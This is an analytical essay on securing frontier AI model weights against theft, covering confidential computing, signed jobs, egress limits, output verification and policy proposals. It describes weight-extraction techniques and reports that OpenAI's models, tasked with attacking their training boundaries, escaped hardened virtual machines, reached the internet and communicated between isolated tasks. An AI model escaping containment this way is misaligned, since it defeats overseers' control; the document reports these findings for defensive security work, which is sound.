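RAND requires protection against physical attacks at SL4, so hardware without it does not meet even that level. Nuclear-style measures can fill this gap more easily than most, though, because opening a server is a separate event that people can schedule and watch. A fleet of 100,000 chips, with eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If technicians had to open one in ten each year, there would be 1,250 openings, or three to four a day. If each opening took an hour, with one person doing the work and another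 watching, the total would be 2,500 working hours a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

Guarding the data centre is not enough if an attacker can extract a key from a similar machine elsewhere. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature cannot show whether the key is still in the chip or has been stolen. An attacker might buy a server of an approved type, extract its key in private and use it to pose as approved hardware. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that developers encrypt weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs. A broker that accepted only those chips would force the attacker to reach one of the developer's own machines. This restriction is harder to arrange when the chips belong to a customer. According to Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres, where the customer's staff would be the ones opening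 the servers.

The weights are also unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, even under Nvidia's confidential computing. Jain and colleagues explain that decrypting them at every use would be too slow, so Nvidia's protection instead controls who may read the memory. Someone who bypasses those controls can read the weights.

CloakLM, software released in June 2026, is designed to make model weights copied from memory less useful to an attacker. Serving software normally stores a model in long, orderly stretches of memory, so an attacker who copies the memory can work out which piece goes where. CloakLM scatters the model across memory in 2-megabyte pages and periodically moves them. It also fills idle capacity on the link between the host and the accelerator to slow down anyone copying data through it.

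In a test on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, CloakLM caused no measurable slowdown. Without it, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 memory pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try one by one.

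Eight hours is a short limit, since a thief who has copied the memory can work on it for years. The test also used existing attacks, and one designed specifically against CloakLM might do better. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They also assume that the host is trustworthy, so CloakLM would not stop an administrator who controls the host. CloakLM is a useful addition to confidential computing but a poor replacement for it.

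### Harmless operations in harmful combinations

Signed code can leak the weights even if nobody tampers with it. An accelerator answers every request by multiplying each layer's weights by an input. If an attacker controls the host and can choose that input and see the result, an input with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else returns one column of the weights. For a layer that takes an input of 16,384 numbers, 16,384 such multiplications return the whole layer. Each one is an ordinary operation, so a check that looks at one operation at a time would allow all of them.

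Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this, and suggest two. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order. Or programmers could combine many operations into one program that keeps its intermediate results hidden from the host, and verify that program as a whole. Both seem well suited to inference, which repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for every answer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, where the sequence changes from one experiment to the next.

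### What researchers have to see

The SL5 draft lists fine-tuning and interpretability, along with training and inference, as work that needs direct access to the weights. That is true of the machines that do the work, but the people who design the experiments can often manage with much less:

| Work | What the machine needs | What the researcher needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights, activations and gradients | Training scores, test results, sample answers |
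| Studying activations | Weights and activations | Selected activations or a summary |
| Studying the weights themselves | Weights | Usually a summary, sometimes individual weights |
| Speeding up the software | Any weights of the right size and format | Timings and performance counters |
| Compressing the model | Weights | Rounding errors and test results |

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers.

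**Fine-tuning** looks the easiest to run as a signed job. The researcher supplies data and settings, and the job returns scores. With one common method, the researcher can even keep the result. The job leaves a layer's original weights W alone and trains two much smaller tables of numbers, A and B:

output = W × input + B × A × input

If W is 16,384 numbers wide and 16,384 high, it contains about 268 million weights. A and B can each be just 16 numbers on their short side, so together they contain 524,288 numbers, or 0.2% as many. A and B are of little use to a thief who does not have W. The accelerator still has to pass gradients through W during training, but the researcher never has to see W. If training changes all the weights instead, it produces a complete new model, which has to stay encrypted like the original.

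Interpretability research is harder to accommodate. Much of it needs only the model's activations, which researchers record and search for patterns, or change to see how the answer changes. But RAND's SL4 rules, as elsiejang1 summarizes them, allow the protected code to output only the model's response and forbid intermediate values such as activations. A developer would therefore need a separate set of approved programs for this research, with their own review.

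Activations also take up a lot of space. A model with 100 layers, each passing on 16,384 two-byte numbers, produces 3.3 megabytes of activations per token (roughly, a word or part of one). A million tokens would produce 3.3 terabytes, more than the 2-terabyte model itself. So researchers would have to do most of the analysis inside the protected system and take out only the findings.

Some interpretability research studies the weights directly, for instance to trace how one part of a layer feeds into the next. A program can do this too if the researcher knows what to look for. Exploratory work is harder to hand to a program, because someone looks at a few hundred weights, notices something odd and decides what to examine next.

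Performance engineering, the work of making a model run faster, seldom requires the real weights. How long a multiplication takes depends mainly on the size and format of the numbers, so engineers can usually test their code on random weights. Confidential computing switches off the performance counters they rely on, but they could use random weights on unprotected machines with the counters on, then submit the finished code for signing.

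Some engineering work depends on the real weights. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, and how much accuracy is lost depends on the real values. Many large models also send each token to only a few of their parts, and the real weights determine which parts are used most. Signed jobs can measure both the accuracy loss and the use of each part, and return a short table. But some bugs appear only with the real weights, and an engineer may not know what to measure until the cause is clear.

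### Who could still reach the weights

If developers moved all the work they could into signed jobs, two groups of people could still reach the weights. One would be the researchers and engineers who do open-ended exploration or track down unusual bugs. Many of them need access only occasionally, so RAND's isolated room, limited to 50 people, might be enough for them.

The other group would control the system. Anyone who can sign code for the accelerators could sign a program that leaks the weights, and anyone who can change the broker's list could send the key to the wrong machine. Two-person approval would be worth the trouble for both jobs. The chip's manufacturer is a harder case because the developer does not control who can use the manufacturer's signing key. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware signed with that key, since firmware controls all the other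 protections, so the key needs as much protection as the developer's own.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups of the weights may defeat the protection. They suggest that developers of dangerous models might keep the weights unreadable, even to themselves, from the start of training. That would require confidential computing across a full training cluster, which is where current hardware is weakest.

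Signed jobs would also slow research. Someone who runs ten small experiments in a day, each depending on the last, would need two working weeks if every program took a day to review. Reviewers could save time by approving one flexible tool that lets researchers change the settings without a new review. But the more the tool allows, the harder it is to be sure that no combination of settings exposes the weights. A tool flexible enough for every researcher would be almost a programming language, and approving it would be much like letting them run any code.

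## Whether outgoing data can be limited enough

Signed code and confidential chips lower the chance that an intruder gets a readable copy of the weights. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time, should still help if those protections fail. It relies on the weights being large and the model's answers being small. A page of 500 words is about 3 kilobytes, so a 2-terabyte model equals roughly 670 million pages. If the connection out of a data centre carries at most 20 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every server inside still needs at least 100 days to send the model out over the network, whether or not anyone notices.

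Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because they are so large. Thieves usually want emails or source code, which are small enough to slip out with ordinary traffic. Like a vault, an upload limit delays thieves, but it does so even while the model is answering customers. Several people had thought of such limits before Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) popularized them.

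### Limits in service and in hardware

Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards have included egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls the limits preliminary. The fuller report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also calls them experimental, whereas many of the other new controls follow established practice.

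Anthropic expected to lower its limits on outgoing data over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. So in 2025 the control served partly to detect theft, and a firm bound on theft was still a goal. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. As a side benefit, the work required staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how.

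The SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data is built into hardware, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the cap, but a developer can calculate one from how long it wants a theft to take. For the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take two years, the average outflow must stay below 2.7 gigabytes a day, or about 32 kilobytes a second. Split among 3,000 employees, that is 0.9 megabytes each per day, or 300 pages of plain text.

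Staff could probably live with such a cap if they mostly read text. A public service sends out far more.

### The time it takes to lose a model

For a service that must send answers all day, the calculation is:

time to lose a model = size of the weights ÷ (daily outflow × share an intruder could divert unnoticed)

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives an example with a 1-terabyte model and about 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. (The paper prints "Gb", normally gigabits, but the sum works only with gigabytes.) Without checks on the content of the traffic, an intruder could in the worst case use all of it and steal the whole model in about a day. If checks keep the share an intruder can use below 0.5%, less than 5 gigabytes of the model can get out each day, and the theft takes over 200 days.

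The table extends the example to other amounts of traffic:

| Daily outflow | No checks (100%) | Share held to 0.5% | Share held to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 2,000 days | 20,000 days |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day | 200 days | 2,000 days |
| 10,000 gigabytes | 2.4 hours | 20 days | 200 days |
| 100,000 gigabytes | 14 minutes | 2 days | 20 days |

The defence weakens as legitimate use grows, even if the checks stay just as good. A hundred times as much traffic cuts 200 days to two, and the developer would have to hold the share to 0.005% to get the 200 days back. Plutonium accounting has the same weakness, since a fixed percentage error hides more material in a larger plant.

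The developer also has to use the extra time that a slower theft gives it. Suppose its other monitoring has a 1% chance each day of catching an intruder. A theft that takes one day then has a 99% chance of succeeding, and one that takes 200 days has a 13% chance. After 200 days, the developer may also have a better model, which would make the stolen one less valuable.

### Checking answers by running them again

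The 0.5% comes from a method for checking whether an answer came from the model. A language model writes one token at a time and chooses at random among the likely ones. The choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so a second run with the same prompt, seed and software should produce the same answer. In practice, chips may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding errors occasionally change a token. Rinberg and colleagues found that this affected only about 2% of positions in the text.

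In one proposed design, a separate verification server reruns a random sample of the answers and flags tokens that an honest run would have been unlikely to produce. Checking a finished answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers carried stolen data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. At 2 kilobytes per answer, 1,000 gigabytes of daily output is 500 million answers.

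Rinberg and colleagues tested the scoring on 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the 0.5% figure comes from the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They calculated the most information that an intruder could get past the check by any method, without staging any thefts. The result is therefore more general than a test against a few known attacks, and they expect real thefts to extract less. But they acknowledge that an intruder could look for prompts and settings that let more information through than ordinary conversations do.

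The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the abstract gives a figure below 10⁻² (1%) and the main text gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). Per million honest tokens, the first would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100. A developer would group the alarms by customer or machine before anyone looked at them, but at the higher rate staff might still tire of them, as the guards at Y-12 seem to have done.

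The calculation depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The intruder has not taken over the verification server.
- A tamper-evident log records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check, or influence the seeds.
- The answers are the only way out, so nobody carries off a disk or uses another channel.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because someone who has broken into the inference servers may well be able to break into the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the verification server its own team, isolating it from the main system and strictly limiting its outgoing data, since it needs to send little more than verdicts. A plutonium plant separates duties similarly by having people without access to the material search the tools and trash. If the intruder takes over the verification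 server, the share returns to 100% and the 200 days fall to one.

The test also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one. Some versions of it would let more information past the check.

### How much data a service sends

Estimates of normal outflow differ widely. Greenblatt argued that the text a developer's best model generates might be comparable in size to its weights, because if customers wanted far more text than the model had been trained on, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training. A rule of thumb from the time was to train on about 20 tokens per weight. A 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights would therefore train on 20 trillion tokens. If it also generated 20 trillion tokens in a year, at 2 bytes each, it would send out about 110 gigabytes a day. Stealing the weights would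 take 18 days without checks, and ten years if checks held the stolen share of outgoing data to 0.5%.

The ceiling on outgoing data is much higher when calculated from hardware. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the output of current chips running DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, at around 10,000 tokens a second per chip or lower. At that rate, the fleet of 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration would send out 173,000 gigabytes a day, and a thief limited to 0.5% of that output could take a 2-terabyte model in a little over two days. If the chips averaged a hundredth of that rate, the theft would take about 230 days.

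Developers can tell from their own traffic where they fall in this range, but outsiders mostly cannot. Greenblatt considered this ratio of generated text to model size the main uncertainty. He gave about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting outgoing data would at least be a useful line of defence. He was not a security expert and described these figures as guesses. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had turned to smaller models, though he noted that they could keep a lot of the generated text inside the data centre by not sending customers the model's reasoning.

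The ratio is worst for cheap, popular models, which are small and generate a lot of text, and best for a very large model with few users. Images also add far more data than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, image generation caused bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second, while text averaged around 10. Rinberg and colleagues' check covers only text, so a service that also sends images would need another way to limit what could leave with them.

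### Compression on both sides

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression can shrink model weights enough to cut the time needed to move them out from months to days. A developer should therefore set its limit on outgoing data according to the size of the smallest version of the model worth stealing.

Ordinary answers compress well too, which lets a developer lower the cap without sending customers less text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. The sender and receiver both run the same small language model, which predicts each next token, so a predictable token takes very little data to send. The small model alone reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Add-ons trained on particular topics,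 such as code or creative writing, reduced this to about 10% when software chose the add-on from the prompt.

In the 1-terabyte example, compressing the text tenfold would let the developer cap traffic at 100 gigabytes a day. Without the verification server, a theft would then take ten days instead of one. The 200 days with the server would not also grow tenfold, because the compressed text still contains every token, including any that got past the check. The lower cap is still a useful second layer because it would hold even if an intruder took over the verification server.

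Compression requires the two copies of the small model to compute exactly the same probabilities. If rounding errors, which also complicate verification, make the copies differ, the text may become unreadable partway through. The receiving copy also has to sit outside the limit, where it sends customers the full text, so it should be a model whose theft the developer could accept, as Greenblatt pointed out.

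Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tried a much tighter limit. A weak model outside the protected system drafted an answer and sent ten yes-or-no questions to a strong model inside, which returned ten bits, one per answer. The researchers propose a service in which the most capable models face the strictest limits and weaker ones write the text that customers see.

The results are a long way from supporting such a service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam that the strong model could answer and the weak one could not, the weak model got 7.9% right with help from the strong model, which had been given the correct answers. The weak model got 6.5% right when it answered its own ten questions instead. Customers who pay for a frontier model would not accept this as a substitute, at least on hard questions.

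### Transfers between clusters

A cap on customers' traffic does not cover the much larger transfers a developer makes for its own purposes. The fleet in the earlier illustration loads a 2-terabyte model about 274 times a day, which moves nearly 550 terabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into this problem when they tested caps as a way to prove to outsiders that a group of chips is not training a model. Inference stayed well below their cap of 1 megabyte a second between servers, but loading the model exceeded it. At that speed, a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to load.

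Two proposals for moving weights under a cap on outgoing data are to allow infrequent bursts or to pass the weights through a trusted server that checks them first. The trusted server looks much safer against theft, because a burst large enough to load a model could also carry out a stolen copy. A developer can avoid most of the difficulty by placing the cap at the edge of the data centre and storing a copy of the weights inside, so that routine loads never cross that boundary.

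Even with a limit on outgoing data, a developer has to send new copies of the weights to its other sites. If it serves a model from 20 sites and replaces the weights every month, it makes 240 transfers a year, or between four and five a week. Two people could approve each one without becoming careless, and the SL5 draft goes further by moving the weights on encrypted physical media. A permanent fast link between sites would be more convenient, but an intruder could use it to send the weights to whichever site had the loosest limit on outgoing data and take them out from there.

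Training across several sites is much harder to fit under a cap on outgoing data. Copies of a model that train together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to their weights. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each exchange would be about 1.3 terabytes and might happen every ten seconds. Each exchange is about as large as the model, so a limit low enough to stop theft of the weights would also prevent this kind of training.

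Newer methods for training across sites exchange data much less often. In a small test on two servers, synchronizing every 500 steps cut the data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Training DeepSeek-R1 with the same interval would still transfer about 23 terabytes a day, 23 times the customer traffic in Rinberg and colleagues' example. A developer that wants a strict limit would have to keep each training run inside one protected site or separately safeguard the link between sites.

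Staff create exceptions too, for instance when they download server logs or the results of large automated tests. Greenblatt suggested moving some of this work to a neighbouring data centre with similar limits. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its security controls, and bypasses of them, among its next steps. Exceptions are especially important for an egress limit because a single exempt transfer can be big enough to carry the whole model.

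## How much of the wide use is necessary

A developer with fewer customers, sites and exceptions can set a tighter egress limit. How many it needs depends partly on the technology, and partly on what it wants to sell and how fast it wants to do research.

### What running a model requires

In the earlier illustration, one copy of a 2-terabyte model ran on 16 chips. Running it requires those chips, software to load the weights, and a channel for prompts and answers. Someone has to maintain the machines, but nobody has to read the weight files while the model runs.

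The number of copies of the weights grows with demand, so a developer that needs 100,000 chips to serve its customers must have thousands of copies. They could all be in one place, though. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the chips would need 150 megawatts, which a single large data centre can supply.

Speed is seldom a good reason to spread copies of the weights around the world. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, and Tokyo is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia's data centres, so a signal takes at least 0.11 seconds to get there and back. That delay is small compared with the ten seconds it takes to generate a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second. An agent that called the model 200 times in an hour would lose about 22 seconds. Live voice is more sensitive to delay, but most text services could run from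 another continent.

The rest of the access footprint has other causes:

| Part of the footprint | Main reasons for it | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Several regions | Backup during outages; laws on where data may go | Resilience, some foreign and regulated customers |
| Several clouds | Scarce chips; customers tied to one cloud | Computing capacity and sales |
| Customers' premises | Customers with isolated networks | Mainly government and military contracts |
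| Broad staff access | Quick debugging and open-ended research | Slower research; new tools |

Of these practices, using several clouds is the hardest to avoid. A developer that cannot get enough chips from one supplier must either place its weights with more than one or turn customers away. It has more freedom over where it sells, since a cloud company can sell access to a model without holding its weights.

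### The case that confinement costs too much

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who doubt that AI systems are worth protecting against the most capable states. Some of them think such protection is impossible, and others think it would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with both groups but sets out their case at length.

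Attackers need to succeed only once, and some have enormous budgets. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars and worked despite Iran's serious efforts to protect the site. AI companies also depend on so much outside code and hardware that they struggle to understand all of it, let alone secure it.

Restricting access to the weights also affects research, because fewer employees can contribute to some of the work. Dividing up information puts fewer people on each problem. Requiring a government security clearance for everyone would exclude many non-citizens whom American companies rely on. Brundage points out that such a measure could destroy the advantage it was meant to protect.

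Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. When Brundage wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of model. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and new security measures halve the speed of its research. If its rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears in six months. With a 10% slowdown, the lead would last two and a half years. The case against confinement is therefore strong if the measures halve a company's speed, but fairly weak if they reduce it by 10%.

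The calculation looks different for a government. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If every American developer slowed by 10% for a year, the United States would lose 1.2 months of that lead. If a theft would wipe out a 7.5-month lead, the slowdown would be worth it if it cut the chance of such a theft that year by more than 16 percentage points. A 50% slowdown would have to cut that chance by more than 80 points.

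This is crude, and it probably exaggerates the damage from theft, because a thief also needs enough chips to run the model and the stolen version soon becomes outdated. But it helps explain why companies and governments disagree. A company's nearest rival is usually another American company that does not intend to steal its weights. The company therefore bears the full loss from slowing down, while much of the benefit goes to the country.

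### Brundage's reply

Brundage would protect much less than the doomers assume. Algorithmic secrets are probably too hard to protect as a group, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are more realistic to protect because they are large and, as RAND also argued, few people need to read them. Brundage would want several people to approve any transfer of weights, and would want hardware at both ends of each cable to let through only certain kinds of data.

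He would also reserve the strictest protection for a few models, such as those that cost billions of dollars or do very sensitive work. But a developer's most valuable model is often the one it most wants to sell, so his proposal is easier to carry out for a model that has not gone on sale or one built for a government.

One possible objection is that a rival might not need the weights at all, because it could train another model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage replies that people sometimes overstate how well distillation works and that some attackers will still want the original model. He doesn't deny that distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful.

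On the nuclear comparison, he accepts that nuclear weapons are easier to secure because they are not in constant use, but points out that planners must also make sure the weapons work when needed. He takes this to show that security and usability can go together. But it supports only the weaker claim that security is compatible with readiness, because a missile can sit unused in its silo for decades. His other example, the root keys behind secure web browsing, has the same weakness, since their owners can keep them offline. The stronger part of his argument concerns the size of the weights and how rarely people need to read them, and it doesn't depend on either comparison.

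Brundage expects costs to fall if companies and governments share them. He wants public or charitable money to pay for confidential computing and for open designs that show developers how to offer inference and fine-tuning without exposing the weights. The designs could include worked examples for GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A company like Anthropic, which uses all three, would otherwise have to solve much the same problem separately for each. Security measures can also make work easier, as single sign-on did by letting employees use one login for many services.

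Experts previously said that confidential computing could not handle production-size models. Nvidia's rack-scale protection has since removed much of that obstacle for inference, but confidential computing is still vulnerable to physical attacks.

### The price of isolation

Training across several sites may be the hardest use to give up. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such training may be infeasible if large transfers have to be made by hand, as in their SL5 draft.

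One speculative proposal is to train a model at several sites with no network link between them for an attacker to break into. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Each site would train its own copy for a day, and couriers would then exchange the updates. For DeepSeek-R1, a courier delivering one 1.3-terabyte update a day would transfer an average of 15 megabytes a second. However, ordinary training might exchange updates every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and copies that go a whole day without an exchange may become too different to combine well.

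The restriction is no burden if the whole training run fits in one facility, so it matters most to a developer whose next model needs more power than any single site can supply. A state is also most likely to target such a developer.

Building secure facilities is another large expense. Nevo wrote that the United States was still years from being able to protect frontier AI against hostile states, and proposed a national programme lasting two to three years. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does the national laboratories. Much of the money would presumably go on buildings and chips that AI developers need anyway, so security itself would add less than the full amount.

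Nevo treats developing these protections and using them as separate burdens. Having the tools ready does not slow research, and a government could wait to require them until a model became important enough. This answers part of the doomers' case, but research would still slow once developers switched the protections on.

### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI provides the most recent evidence on how much isolation a frontier developer can tolerate. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

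OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the "offline world" the company had to build for models in training. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

OpenAI resumed frontier training after an 11-day pause. That is a small part of a year's work, although the figure excludes the engineering and any lasting loss of speed. It is still good evidence against the claim that frontier research requires a live connection.

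But OpenAI made the change mainly to contain its models. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the change followed a series of incidents. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) lists the reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, and does not include preventing weight theft among them.

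An offline training system makes theft harder because it removes ways for an outsider to get in or send weights out. It doesn't reduce the number of engineers and administrators who can reach the weights. OpenAI also distinguishes these research settings from those where customers use its released models, so a model doesn't automatically keep this protection once customers are using it.

### Restricted releases

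Developers can narrow the use of a model in several ways, and some of them leave access to the weights unchanged:

| Restriction | Access to outputs | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Selected customers only, but a public model has the same weights | Fewer people get the less restricted version | No change |
| Selected customers only, with weights used nowhere else | Fewer customers | Fewer running copies, perhaps fewer sites |
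| Internal use only | Staff only | No copies for customers or on their premises |
| Training without live internet | No change for customers | Fewer network routes in and out |
| Suspension of a service | None while it lasts | No change unless the developer deletes or seals copies |

None of these restrictions by itself reduces the number of employees who can read the weights. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5, belongs in the first row. A company that uses a model only internally may also run a great many copies of it, especially if the model does much of the research.

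Restricting outputs can still protect weights indirectly. In the earlier example of a 1-terabyte model with checks on its answers, cutting outgoing traffic from 10,000 to 100 gigabytes a day increased the time needed to steal the weights from 20 days to 2,000. A restricted release could slow a theft that much, but only if the same weights were not also used to serve the public on less protected machines. A restricted release also gives a rival fewer answers to use for distillation.

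*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government forced two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Round-the-clock service is therefore a commercial commitment that a developer can break under enough pressure. But switching off the service doesn't by itself make the weights safer, because an idle copy on a badly protected server can still be stolen.

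### Clearing the plutonium out of Livermore

Nuclear agencies have faced a similar choice between convenience and keeping material at fewer sites. The National Nuclear Security Administration finished removing the most sensitive material from Lawrence Livermore in 2012. The laboratory kept small quantities for research, but its scientists had to go to other sites for work that required more. The government paid only once to pack and ship the material, but scientists still face travel and delays.

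In return, Livermore no longer had to maintain the guards and barriers that a bomb's worth of material requires. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security for such material in 2012. If we assume, only for illustration, that clearing a smaller site saves a fifth of that, the saving would be $30 million a year, or $300 million over a decade.

Consolidating weights would probably inconvenience users much less than consolidating plutonium. Livermore's scientists must travel to Los Alamos to work with plutonium there, but they can use the o3 model on Venado over a secure network. The financial savings would also be smaller. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators at, say, $30,000 each holds $3 billion in chips, so its owner would need guards even after deleting every frontier model. The main benefit would be fewer places from which a thief could take the weights.

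Nuclear agencies have also converted research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel below the 20% threshold. Fuel at 19.75% needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel at 93% to contain the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers had to develop denser fuels. The closest equivalent in AI is to serve the public a weaker model and keep the strongest one in a protected facility. A good replacement fuel lets a reactor do nearly the same work, but customers might well notice that a model is weaker.

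### Who might pay or compel

Companies are unlikely to pay for all this by themselves. Nevo gives two reasons: they suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A rule that slowed all American developers equally would keep them from falling behind each other but would still help foreign competitors catch up.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, *Just Security*, 30 November 2026) want Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This fits the calculation above, in which the country had more to gain from slower and safer research than any one company did.

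An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would make AI safeguards compulsory. Its stated aim is to treat AI as the country already treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, testing whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

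The Department of Energy's hazard categories rank nuclear facilities by the harm an accidental release could do, so they are an imperfect model for preventing theft. Separate categories, based on the quantity and type of material, determine how strongly a site must guard against thieves. An AI scale meant to prevent theft would have to rank weights by what someone could do with them after removing the developer's filters. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would then belong at the same level, even though Anthropic sells them differently.

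Examiners could also press a company to justify each additional site or reader, much as nuclear regulators do. But the framework would give examiners full access to facilities and models, which would increase the number of people with access to the models it is meant to protect, though they could do most of their testing through a copy-resistant interface. The framework's stated penalties concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, so it is less clear what would happen to a company that protected a purely commercial model badly.

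IAPS's proposals are more modest. Agencies and companies would run a small secure-inference pilot to find out whether advanced protection is feasible and what it costs. The National Security Agency would offer to help detect threats to developers and the data centres that house their weights. A pilot would cost much less than Nevo's full-scale facilities and could measure the slowdown that Brundage and the doomers can so far only estimate.
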